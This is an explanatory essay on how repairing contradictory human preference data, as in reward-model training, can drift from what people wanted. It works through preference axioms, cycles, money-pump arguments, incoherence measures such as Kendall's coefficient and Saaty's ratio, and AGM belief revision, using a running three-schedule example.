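# How far repairing inconsistent preferences moves an AI from what people wanted

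## What repairing inconsistent preferences means

People contradict themselves when they say what they prefer, and they contradict one another even more often. Repair is any procedure that turns such contradictory data into a consistent ranking or set of scores. Economists and philosophers have long studied the problem, and it now matters in practice because many AI systems learn what to do from human comparisons. A company that trains a chatbot shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better. It uses many thousands of these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. The judgments can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of numbers can reproduce a circle, so the procedure changes or discards part of what people said. How much people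 lose as a result depends on what one takes them to have wanted in the first place.

### Preferences, rankings and scores

Economists and philosophers treat a preference as a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from one relation, "at least as good as". Someone strictly prefers X to Y if they consider X at least as good as Y but don't consider Y at least as good as X. If they consider each at least as good as the other, they are indifferent between them.

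A person's comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and the same holds for "at least as good as". The options can then be ranked from best to worst, possibly with ties, and each can be given a number u so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. This assignment is called a utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. Transitivity is necessary for a utility function to exist, and it is also sufficient when preferences are complete and the options are countable, a point that *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* takes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Any list of chatbot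 answers is countable.

Representing preferences between gambles requires giving each outcome a number, so that a preferred gamble has a higher probability-weighted average, called its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by EJT for AI safety researchers, sets these out in words. Continuity means, roughly, that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Independence means that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and any third option to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

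### Missing preferences and conflicting ones

A person can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally. EJT's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the owner prefers neither, and then a dollar is added to the egg. If the two were exactly equal in value, the owner would now prefer the egg with the dollar, just as they would prefer the larger of two sums of money. If the owner still has no preference, there is a gap, and the preferences are incomplete. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay on repair methods, draws preferences as arrows between points. It shows indifference as a pair of arrows, one in each direction, and incompleteness as the absence of an arrow.

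Gaps in a person's preferences are not contradictions. The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options, "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, 2026). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people have incomplete preferences. Some gaps close in only one way once the person thinks or learns more, and others could close in several ways. Some never close, as when a person cannot say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of a friend.

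The distinction matters because filling a gap adds a preference the person never stated, while breaking a cycle overrules one they did state. Most feedback data don't show whether the person's preferences have a gap or a cycle. Annotators usually have to pick a winner, with no option to answer "neither", and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this can make a fully rational person look error-prone. If the owner has to choose between the egg and the album ten times, they may well pick the egg sometimes and the album other times, and the record will look contradictory.

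### How answers come to conflict

The best-known conflict is the preference cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle can arise even when each judgment is reasonable on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the other two colours equally attractive. Groups can also produce cycles when no member does. If three people rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and it applies directly to reward models because they learn from pooled judgments.

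People also answer the same question differently on different occasions. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) reports that survey researchers have found this in about a quarter of respondents for at least 75 years, even when nothing material has changed. In the experiment in *Stochastic choice and preferences for randomization*, the experimenters told subjects beforehand that some questions would be repeated several times in a row. A large majority still varied their answers, so forgetting doesn't fully explain the inconsistency.

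Preferences can also depend on framing, or how a question is put. *A quantum probabilistic framework for reasoning coherence under contextual variability* collects evidence that choices shift with the order of presentation and with the addition of an option that ought to be irrelevant. Not every such shift is a fault. A polite guest declines the last apple in a bowl but takes it when there is also an orange. Her choice between "apple" and "nothing" changes with the menu only because the word "apple" leaves out whether she would be taking the last piece of fruit.

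The last kind concerns gambles and takes its name from the economist Maurice Allais, who described it in 1953. Offered $1 million for certain, or else an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people take the shot at five. Write u0, u1 and u5 for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. The first choice requires

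0.11 u1 > 0.10 u5 + 0.01 u0,

and the second requires exactly the reverse. No utilities fit both. There is no cycle here, and the person may rank all four gambles without a loop. What fails is independence: the two choices differ only in an 89% chance of something that both options in each pair share, a million in the first case and nothing in the second. This sort of conflict is also harder to repair. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* offers methods for plain options but none for a representation of gambles broad enough to include the patterns people commonly report.

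A conflict between preferences may or may not be an error. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) note that violations of transitivity pose little problem for economics if they are noise, but a serious one if they reflect what people really prefer.

### Why a designer repairs at all

The first reason is that a system that looks for the best option needs there to be one. In a cycle every option loses to another, so the rule "choose something at least as good as everything else" returns nothing. Scores can't represent a cycle accurately either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses in a loop, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. In the Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model behind most reward models, each option has one score, and the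 difference between two scores determines the probability that one beats the other. A probability of 2/3 corresponds to a difference of log 2, about 0.69, so the three differences round the loop should add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. But the differences round a loop always add up to zero, whatever the scores, so at least one of the three comparisons has to fit badly.

Most systems use scores, but a designer can avoid them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Nash learning, which keeps the structure of the pairwise comparisons by treating them as payoffs in a game between two policies.

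The second reason is that cyclic preferences look exploitable. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean offers a candidate three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500, but prefers C to A, because a $1,000 difference in pay is enough to outweigh rank. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 more to swap C for B, and $20 more to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

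A candidate who foresees the whole series of offers can avoid paying in this version by stopping at C. Accepting the second swap would lead to accepting the third and paying for A, which the candidate likes less than C. Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for good in return for a small payment. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses that too, C. The candidate would take C over A at the last offer. Foreseeing this, the candidate would take B at the second offer, because the candidate prefers B to C. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore lead to B, and the candidate prefers A to B even after a small payment. So the candidate pays, though refusing every offer would have kept A for free.

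The money pump argument requires options that one can trade for money, and some sum small enough that each swap remains worthwhile. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, adds that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference, not other failures of transitivity, and that critics have disputed both of its steps, from cycle to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality.

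Writers on AI safety have often gone much further and concluded that any sufficiently capable agent must have a utility function or else lose things it values for no gain. EJT replies that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with expected utility but doesn't address exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on assumptions about how agents choose, and those assumptions are weakest for completeness. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all presuppose completeness, and an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Gustafsson's separate argument for completeness rules out such policies, on the ground that only the options still open should guide a choice and that anything already passed up is a sunk cost. The dispute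 is therefore over whether an agent may take its past refusals into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may, and conclude that rational agents need not have a utility function. But EJT's defence assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so it covers incomplete preferences and not cyclic ones.

Even a flawless money pump would show only that the candidate should not hold all three preferences. Dropping any one of them would break the loop, so the designer would still have the hard task of choosing which to drop.

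### Three senses of drift

Drift is the gap between the repaired preferences and what the person wanted. But "what the person wanted" can mean at least three things, and the repaired preferences can be close to one and far from another.

Drift from the stated data is the number of stated comparisons, or their total weight, that the repaired ranking contradicts. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* uses a similar measure, the number of arrows that must be added or removed to reach a consistent ranking, to give up as few of the person's judgments as possible. Anyone with the data can compute drift from it, but unless someone supplies weights, a slip of the finger counts the same as a deep conviction.

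Drift from a hidden preference is defined only if the person has a consistent underlying preference and their answers reflect it with noise. In the standard model of this kind, which Dong and colleagues use, each annotator has a fixed utility for every response, random noise disturbs it at each comparison, and the chance of preferring y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the utility of y minus that of y′. Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. If the model is right, a cycle in the data may be due to chance, and a repair that overrules many answers can be closer to the person's true preference than one that overrules few. But nobody observes the utilities, so any estimate of this drift depends on the noise model being accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from the ideal systematically, for example through framing effects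 and loss aversion, rather than randomly.

Drift from what the person would endorse depends on how they would judge the repaired ranking if they saw it. Philosophers discuss a more demanding standard, the preferences someone would have after careful, calm and fully informed deliberation. Endorsement can also involve second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. A smoker may choose the cigarette every time and still wish not to want it. A repair that matched all those choices would not drift from the data, but it would drift far from what the smoker endorses. This sense of drift is perhaps the closest to what people care about, and it is the hardest to determine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no easy way to work out what anyone would prefer after such ideal deliberation. Some psychologists also hold that people construct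 preferences when asked, in which case endorsement may depend on how someone presents the result.

Another of Gustafsson's examples shows that two repairs can fit a person's stated preferences equally well even though the person would accept only one of them. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three, which makes the preferences a cycle. The ranking "one, two, three" contradicts only the preference for three over one, and the ranking "three, one, two" contradicts only the preference for two over three, so both fit the stated preferences equally well. A drinker whose main concern is to cut down on sugar would accept the first and be baffled by the second.

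### The running example

Imagine that one person compares three work schedules, A, B and C. Each pair comes up 20 times, which makes 60 answers.

| Pair | Answers for the first | Answers for the second | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15 | 5 | A over B |
| B and C | 12 | 8 | B over C |
| C and A | 11 | 9 | C over A |

The person wavers within every pair, so even following the majority each time would contradict 5 + 8 + 9 = 22 of the 60 answers. The three verdicts also form a cycle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each of the six ways to rank the three schedules without ties therefore contradicts at least one verdict. Allowing ties does not help, because every verdict is strict.

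The person's preferences may not be cyclic. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) tests 20 language models for transitivity using several criteria, two of which give different results for these numbers. P(AB) is the share of answers that favour A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, P(AC) is too. Here they are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, so the data fail. The mixture model allows the person to hold different rankings at different times, provided that each is transitive. For three options, it requires that P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) be no more than 1, however the letters are assigned. Here the sum is 0.90, and the other assignments also pass.

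The answers in the table could have come from someone whose ranking changed between rounds but who never contradicted themselves within one. Suppose the 60 answers came in 20 rounds, with all three pairs in each round, and the person ranked the schedules A-B-C in 7 rounds, C-A-B in 6, B-C-A in 5 and A-C-B in 2. That gives 15 answers for A over B, 12 for B over C and 11 for C over A, exactly as in the table. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with one person's changing moods in place of the voters. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same mixture test to people who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. As its title indicates, choices that shift from one occasion to the next can still be transitive. If the schedule data arose like this, the person has several hidden rankings, so there is no single ranking for a repair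 to recover.

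## Measuring how inconsistent preferences are

The schedule data contain a cycle, but a designer can't tell from that alone whether the person is badly confused or nearly consistent. An incoherence measure quantifies how far a set of preferences or beliefs is from consistency. Researchers have proposed many such measures for rankings, ratios, purchases and probabilities, and these measures count different things.

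### Cyclic triples and reversals

When a person has picked a winner in every pair of options, the simplest measure of inconsistency is the number of cyclic triples, which are sets of three options that beat one another in a loop. Longer loops don't have to be counted separately because the options in any loop include a cyclic triple, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triple. If A beats C, then A, C and D do.

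The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient in 1940. In a triple without a loop, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins is therefore the winner of s(s − 1)/2 such triples, and adding these up over all options gives the number of triples without a loop. The rest are cyclic:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is ζ = 1 − T/Tmax, where T is the number of cyclic triples among n options and Tmax is the largest number possible. Tmax is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. The coefficient is 1 when there are no cyclic triples and 0 when there are as many as possible.

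R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces an example from the 1940 paper, a dog's choices among six foods. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. Of the 20 triples, 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 15 have no loop, which leaves 5 that do. The maximum is 8, so ζ is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. R Documentation describes this as moderate consistency, but a dog choosing at random would also average 5 loops, because three coin flips produce a loop in two of their eight possible patterns, and a quarter of 20 is 5. A ζ of zero matches random choice only when there are many options.

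In the running example, each schedule wins once, so T = 1, Tmax = 1 and ζ = 0, the worst possible score. With three options, ζ can only be 0 or 1. It also does not reflect how narrowly C beat A, by 11 answers to 9. If the person had chosen A in two of the 11 answers that favored C, ζ would be 1.

The other common measure for rankings, which Slater proposed in 1961, is the smallest number of verdicts one has to reverse to remove every loop. Four of the dog's five loops include its choice of apple over meat, and reversing that choice breaks all four. The fifth, in which biscuit beats pear, pear beats cheese and cheese beats biscuit, takes one more reversal, for a total of two. Reversing any of the three verdicts breaks this last loop, so three rankings are equally close to the data. Mass et al. (1995) call such rankings nearest adjoining orders. Finding them requires special algorithms when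 there are many options.

These two measures can rank two people's inconsistency in opposite orders. Suppose each person compares six schedules, A through F. The first person's verdicts follow the ranking A-B-C-D-E-F, except that this person prefers F to A. That verdict forms a loop with each of the four schedules in between, so there are four cyclic triples, and one reversal removes them all. The second person has a loop among A, B and C and another among D, E and F, and prefers each of the first three schedules to each of the last three. That makes two cyclic triples, and removing them takes two reversals. The first person therefore has twice as many cyclic triples as the second but needs half as many reversals.

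Both measures assume that people prefer one option in every pair. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) extends the coefficient to people who may also answer "equal". With four options, the maximum number of inconsistent triples then rises from two to four, because a triple also counts as inconsistent if X equals Y and Y equals Z but the person prefers X to Z. This is right if "equal" means equally good. But the owner of the Fabergé egg, who still has no preference after the extra dollar, would give these same answers on a form with no box for "can't say", and the extended coefficient would count the missing preference as a contradiction.

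Consistency within one set of answers is also different from stability across several sets. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small open language models compare pairs of homeless households and emergency patients to decide who should come first. LLaMA had the highest ζ on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings agreed most from run to run, but Qwen had the lowest ζ on three of the four datasets. In principle, a judge who picks a new ranking at random for each run, and answers according to it, has a ζ of 1 every time but no stability across runs. The person with the schedules may be similar. If they held one of four rankings in each of the 20 rounds, ζ was 1 in every round and is 0 only when the verdicts are pooled.

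Pokharel and colleagues also checked how the share of cyclic triples changes with the number of options, n. In a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores, only options with similar scores are likely to form loops, so the share falls roughly as 1/n². In the language models' answers, the share stayed about constant as n grew. Noise around a single set of evenly spaced scores would not produce that pattern. The coefficient can't separate noise from other causes because it reduces the cyclic part of the data, which the least-squares method HodgeRank isolates, to a single number.

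### Ratio judgments

Some methods ask how many times better one option is than another. The best known is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method by Thomas Saaty. If A is twice as good as B and B three times as good as C, then A should be six times as good as C. Saaty's consistency ratio measures departures from this rule. It starts from the largest eigenvalue λ of the table of ratios, a number that equals n if the table is fully consistent and exceeds n otherwise:

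CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1), and CR = CI/RI

RI is the average CI of randomly filled tables. *Are inconsistent decision better?* (Ishizaka and Antoniades) lists Saaty's RI values, including 0.58 for three options, 0.90 for four and 1.12 for five. Under the usual rule, a table is acceptable if its CR is below 10%.

For three options, λ = 1 + k^(1/3) + k^(−1/3), where k is the product of the ratios around the loop. In the running example, we can treat the odds in the table as if the person had stated them as ratios. The ratio is 15 to 5, or 3, for A over B, 1.5 for B over C, and about 1.22 for C over A. Their product is 5.5, but it would be 1 if the preferences were consistent. This gives λ = 3.33 and CI = 0.166, so CR is 29%, almost three times the limit.

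The ratio depends on how strong the stated preferences are, and it can be low even when they form a cycle. Someone who considers A twice as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A only twice as good as C has a CR of about 12%. They fail the test, although all three answers fit the ranking A-B-C and a designer who needs only a ranking has nothing to repair. Someone who considers A 1.1 times as good as B, B 1.1 times as good as C, and C 1.1 times as good as A has a CR of only 0.8%. They pass, although their answers form a cycle and the designer has to overrule one of them to get a ranking.

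Ishizaka and Antoniades note the criticism that the 10% cut-off is arbitrary. A person passes if their answers are less than a tenth as inconsistent as a random table, which is no evidence that the resulting scores reflect what the person wants. Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues, in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, add that RI has to be simulated and depends on the highest ratio the scale allows. Their students averaged about 1% when comparing the sizes of countries on a map but between 9% and 13% when comparing summer houses, so the cut-off also falls in the middle of ordinary behaviour. Koczkodaj's alternative measure uses only the most inconsistent triple. In the example with a ratio of 2 where consistency required 6, it is the smaller of |1 − 2/6| and |1 − 6/2|, which is 0.67. The designer can use it to find which answers to ask about again, but nobody has established a general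 threshold for it.

*Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (Bose, 2025) proposes counting preference reversals. The method computes weights for the options from the full table of pairwise comparisons, then again from each set of three options. A reversal occurs when the two computations disagree about which option in a pair is better. In one table of five options, the full computation gives a weight of 0.137 to *a* and 0.337 to *d*, so *d* is better. Using only *a*, *d* and *e*, the weights are 0.180 for *a* and 0.099 for *d*, so *a* is better. The table has seven reversals out of a possible 30.

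To turn reversals into a test, Bose simulated 180,000 tables, used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups by how often reversals occurred and how large they were, and labelled the groups consistent and inconsistent. A classifier trained on the same two quantities matched the labels 97% of the time, compared with 50% for Saaty's ratio. Because the labels came from reversals, this is weak evidence that the new test is better at finding what a person would recognise as a contradiction. The test also can't assess the running example, which has only three options. The only set of three is the full table, so no reversal is possible.

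### Purchases and choices from menus

Economists often have to infer people's preferences from what they buy. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the basket they bought. For example, suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each week. In week 1, the shopper buys basket X for $10, when basket Y would have cost $9. In week 2, after prices change, the shopper buys Y for $10, when X would have cost $8. The two purchases reveal contradictory preferences.

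In 1973, the economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring such a conflict by the share of every budget one would have to cut to remove it. A 10% cut leaves $9, just enough to buy Y in week 1, so buying X no longer counts as preferring X to Y. Afriat's efficiency index is the remaining share, 90%. Houtman and Maks (1985) instead count how many observations one has to drop to make the rest consistent, which here is one of the two.

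The money pump index of Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper's inconsistent choices. The trader buys Y at week 1 prices for $9 and X at week 2 prices for $8, and sells the shopper X in week 1 and Y in week 2 for $10 each. The profit is $3 on the shopper's $20 of spending, or 15%.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, proposed the swaps index, which needs no prices. For each choice, it counts the options on the menu that a candidate ranking P places above the chosen one. It weights each count by f, that observation's share of the data, and finds the ranking with the smallest total. The table uses their notation, in which a is the person's choice from menu A.

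| Index | Formula | Shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency | 1 − the smallest cut to all budgets that removes every conflict | 0.90 |
| Houtman-Maks | minimum over P of Σ f(A, a), summed over choices that contradict P | 0.50 |
| Money pump, for one cycle | profit round the cycle / spending in the cycle | 0.15 |
| Swaps | minimum over P of Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a) | 0.50 |

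Unlike Houtman-Maks, the measures in the last two rows take account of how serious a mistake is. If someone with otherwise consistent choices once picks the second-best of ten options, the swaps index counts one swap. If they pick the worst, it counts nine. Houtman-Maks counts one dropped observation in both cases.

This difference showed up when Apesteguia and Ballester applied the indices to a 2001 experiment in which 128 people, aged about 7, 11 or 21, each chose from 11 menus of two goods in varying amounts. Seventy were fully consistent. Among the others, the swaps and Houtman-Maks indices mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but they ranked some people differently. Making participant 119 consistent requires dropping two choices, and making participant 60 consistent requires dropping three, so participant 60 is less consistent by Houtman-Maks. Participant 119 is less consistent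 by the swaps index, because that participant's two mistakes were serious and take five swaps, while participant 60's three were mild and take three. The correlation between the swaps index and Afriat's was only 0.51, since Afriat's index depends on the most severe conflict and ignores how many others there are.

The swaps index measures inconsistency and selects a ranking in the same step. In the running example every menu has two options, so the index counts the answers each ranking contradicts, as Houtman-Maks does. A-B-C contradicts the fewest, 5 + 8 + 11 = 24 of the 60, so the index is 24/60, or 0.40, and it selects A-B-C. The next best ranking, C-A-B, contradicts 26, and the worst, C-B-A, contradicts 36. Following the majority in every pair would contradict 22 answers, so the cycle adds only two. Almost all of the person's inconsistency comes from giving different answers to the same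 pair, which ζ doesn't measure.

Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that the selected ranking is the person's true one if two conditions hold. The person must choose the better of any two options more often than the worse, counting all menus that contain both, and the data must cover every menu. Several standard models of random error meet the first condition, but a person who overlooks good options may not. Lu (2023) extends the result to ordinary consumer choice and finds that some models there also meet the condition while others violate it. No ranking meets the first condition in the schedule data, because the majority choices form a cycle. The cycle may be due to chance in a small sample. Someone who prefers A to C and chooses A 55% of the time has about a one in four chance of choosing it nine times or fewer out of 20.

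### Degrees of belief

Philosophers have developed similar measures for probabilities, where they can use a theorem that has no counterpart for preferences. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to rain tomorrow morning and 0.55 to rain at any time tomorrow. The forecast is incoherent, meaning that it breaks the rules of probability, because rain at any time tomorrow must be at least as likely as rain tomorrow morning.

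One measure of inconsistency is the distance from a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set. Babic attributes this approach to the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel, and objects that it makes comparisons between incoherent people too sensitive to luck. For the forecaster, the nearest coherent pair by ordinary distance is 0.75 and 0.75, so each probability has to move by 0.20, a total change of 0.40.

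Another measure is the largest loss that an opponent could guarantee. The forecaster should be willing to pay 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains in the morning, and to sell for 55 cents a ticket worth $1 if it rains at all. Both trades together cost the forecaster 40 cents. If it rains in the morning, the two payouts cancel. If it rains only later, the forecaster owes another dollar, and if it stays dry, neither ticket pays out. The forecaster therefore loses at least 40 cents in every case. This matches the total change of 0.40 because, when no ticket is worth more than $1, the largest loss an opponent can guarantee equals the smallest total change that restores coherence.

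The same beliefs produce a larger sure loss when the tickets are larger, so *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the loss by the amount each side has invested in the bets. If that amount is the most the forecaster could lose on each ticket, it is 95 + 45 = 140 cents, and the rate is 40/140, about 29%. The choice of divisor is debatable, and *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) compares several, from the bookmaker's viewpoint, the gambler's and a neutral one.

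Apart from bets, coherence is worth having for the sake of accuracy. A common penalty for forecasting an event with probability p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. This rule is proper, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by announcing the probability they believe. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) considered continuous proper rules with penalties added up over events. They proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast gets a lower penalty whatever happens, and that no other forecast is guaranteed to beat a coherent one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to rules that don't simply add up penalties.

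The table shows the total penalty for the incoherent forecast and three coherent ones. In each heading, the first number is the probability of rain in the morning and the second is the probability of rain at any time.

| Weather | 0.95, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.95, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the morning | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.005 |
| Rain only later | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 | 0.905 |
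| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 | 1.805 |

The forecast of 0.75 and 0.75 has a lower penalty than the incoherent one in every row. Plotting each forecast as a point shows why. The three kinds of weather are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The incoherent forecast lies outside the triangle, and moving it to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. The squared distance moved is 0.08, and the penalty falls by at least that much in all three kinds of weather.

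The table also shows the limits of the theorem. The pair 0.60 and 0.90, from Predd and colleagues, also beats the incoherent forecast, although it expresses quite different beliefs. Raising the second probability to 0.95 restores coherence but makes the forecast worse on a dry day. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) argues more generally that some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, but that being less incoherent is not the same as being more accurate.

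### Why the theorem does not cover preferences

The theorem judges forecasts by the actual weather, but no event shows whether schedule A is really better for someone than schedule C. The theorem therefore doesn't show that repairing preferences must bring them closer to the truth. The designer can check a repaired ranking against the person's answers, but those answers are the data that needed repair.

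The argument fails even if we assume that the person has a true ranking. Suppose the penalty is the number of pairs on which a set of verdicts disagrees with that ranking. Repairing the three majority verdicts to A-B-C overrules the verdict C over A. If the true ranking is B-C-A, the original verdicts contain one error, A over B, and the repaired ranking contains two, A over B and A over C. Any other repair can also increase the penalty, because it overrules at least one verdict and there is a possible true ranking on which the verdicts it overruled were right.

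A version of the theorem holds if the designer accepts probabilities instead of a single ranking. The designer can treat the three verdicts as a forecast that gives a probability of 1 to each of "A is truly above B", "B is truly above C" and "C is truly above A". This forecast is incoherent, since the three can't all be true. Giving each a probability of 2/3 is coherent and has a lower squared penalty whichever of the six possible rankings is true. But this new forecast amounts to an equal mixture of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so a designer who needs one ranking still has to choose between them.

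### Distance to consistency as a lower bound

The distance from the stated data to the nearest consistent preferences is a lower bound on how far any repair drifts from that data. Any repair that produces a strict ranking of the three schedules must contradict at least 24 of the 60 answers, so a method that contradicts 30 contradicts six more than consistency requires. The minimum number of reversals, the Houtman-Maks index and the swaps index each give such a bound in their own units. Saaty's ratio does not, because it compares a table with random tables rather than with the nearest consistent one.

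The bound gives much less information about drift from a hidden preference. If the person has a single true ranking, at least 24 of the answers disagree with it, but which answers those are depends on the ranking. The nearest ranking can have at most twice as many errors as the data it replaces, because it is at least as close to the data as the true ranking is. It reaches that limit when the true ranking is B-C-A. Since nobody knows how many errors the data contains, nobody knows how many errors this limit allows.

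Drift from what the person would endorse has no bound, even when the measured inconsistency is zero. A smoker who always chooses the cigarette is consistent, even if they would rather quit. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for language models that decide who gets housing first, since their measures cannot detect bias that is perfectly consistent.

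## Minimal change in belief revision, applied to preferences

Repairing the three schedule verdicts means overruling at least one of them, and an obvious policy is to overrule no more than consistency requires. Logicians have studied this principle of minimal change mostly for beliefs. The standard theory is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in a 1985 paper. Applying it to inconsistent preferences takes some adjustment, because it assumes the person's views were consistent to begin with.

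### The AGM theory

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a belief set, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. If Cn(X) stands for all the logical consequences of X, then K is a belief set when K = Cn(K). Nobody consciously holds all the consequences of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) reports the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer to this problem, which is that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, not just what they actually believe.

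A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it.

Suppose someone believes that the alarm is off and the door is locked, and then learns that the alarm is on. Expansion, which only adds the new belief, would leave them with a contradiction. In a revision, they first give up the belief that the alarm is off and then add the belief that it is on. The Levi identity expresses this as K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p".

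A rational revision should satisfy the following postulates. The first six are basic, and the last two concern learning two things together.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The person accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | The result contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new information together. |
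| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p | If there is no conflict, the person gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K \* p | Only contradictory information can produce a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, then K \* p = K \* q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K \* (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K \* p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing beyond learning p and then adding q. |
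| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K \* p, then (K \* p) + q ⊆ K \* (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the result of learning p, learning both together loses nothing by comparison. |

The postulates don't determine which old beliefs to give up. AGM's construction uses remainders, the subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence but would if they contained any more of K. Maxichoice contraction keeps a single remainder, full meet contraction keeps only what all the remainders share, and partial meet contraction selects the best remainders and keeps what they share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction followed by an expansion satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when it can be constructed using partial meet contraction. All eight postulates hold when a transitive ranking determines which remainders are best.

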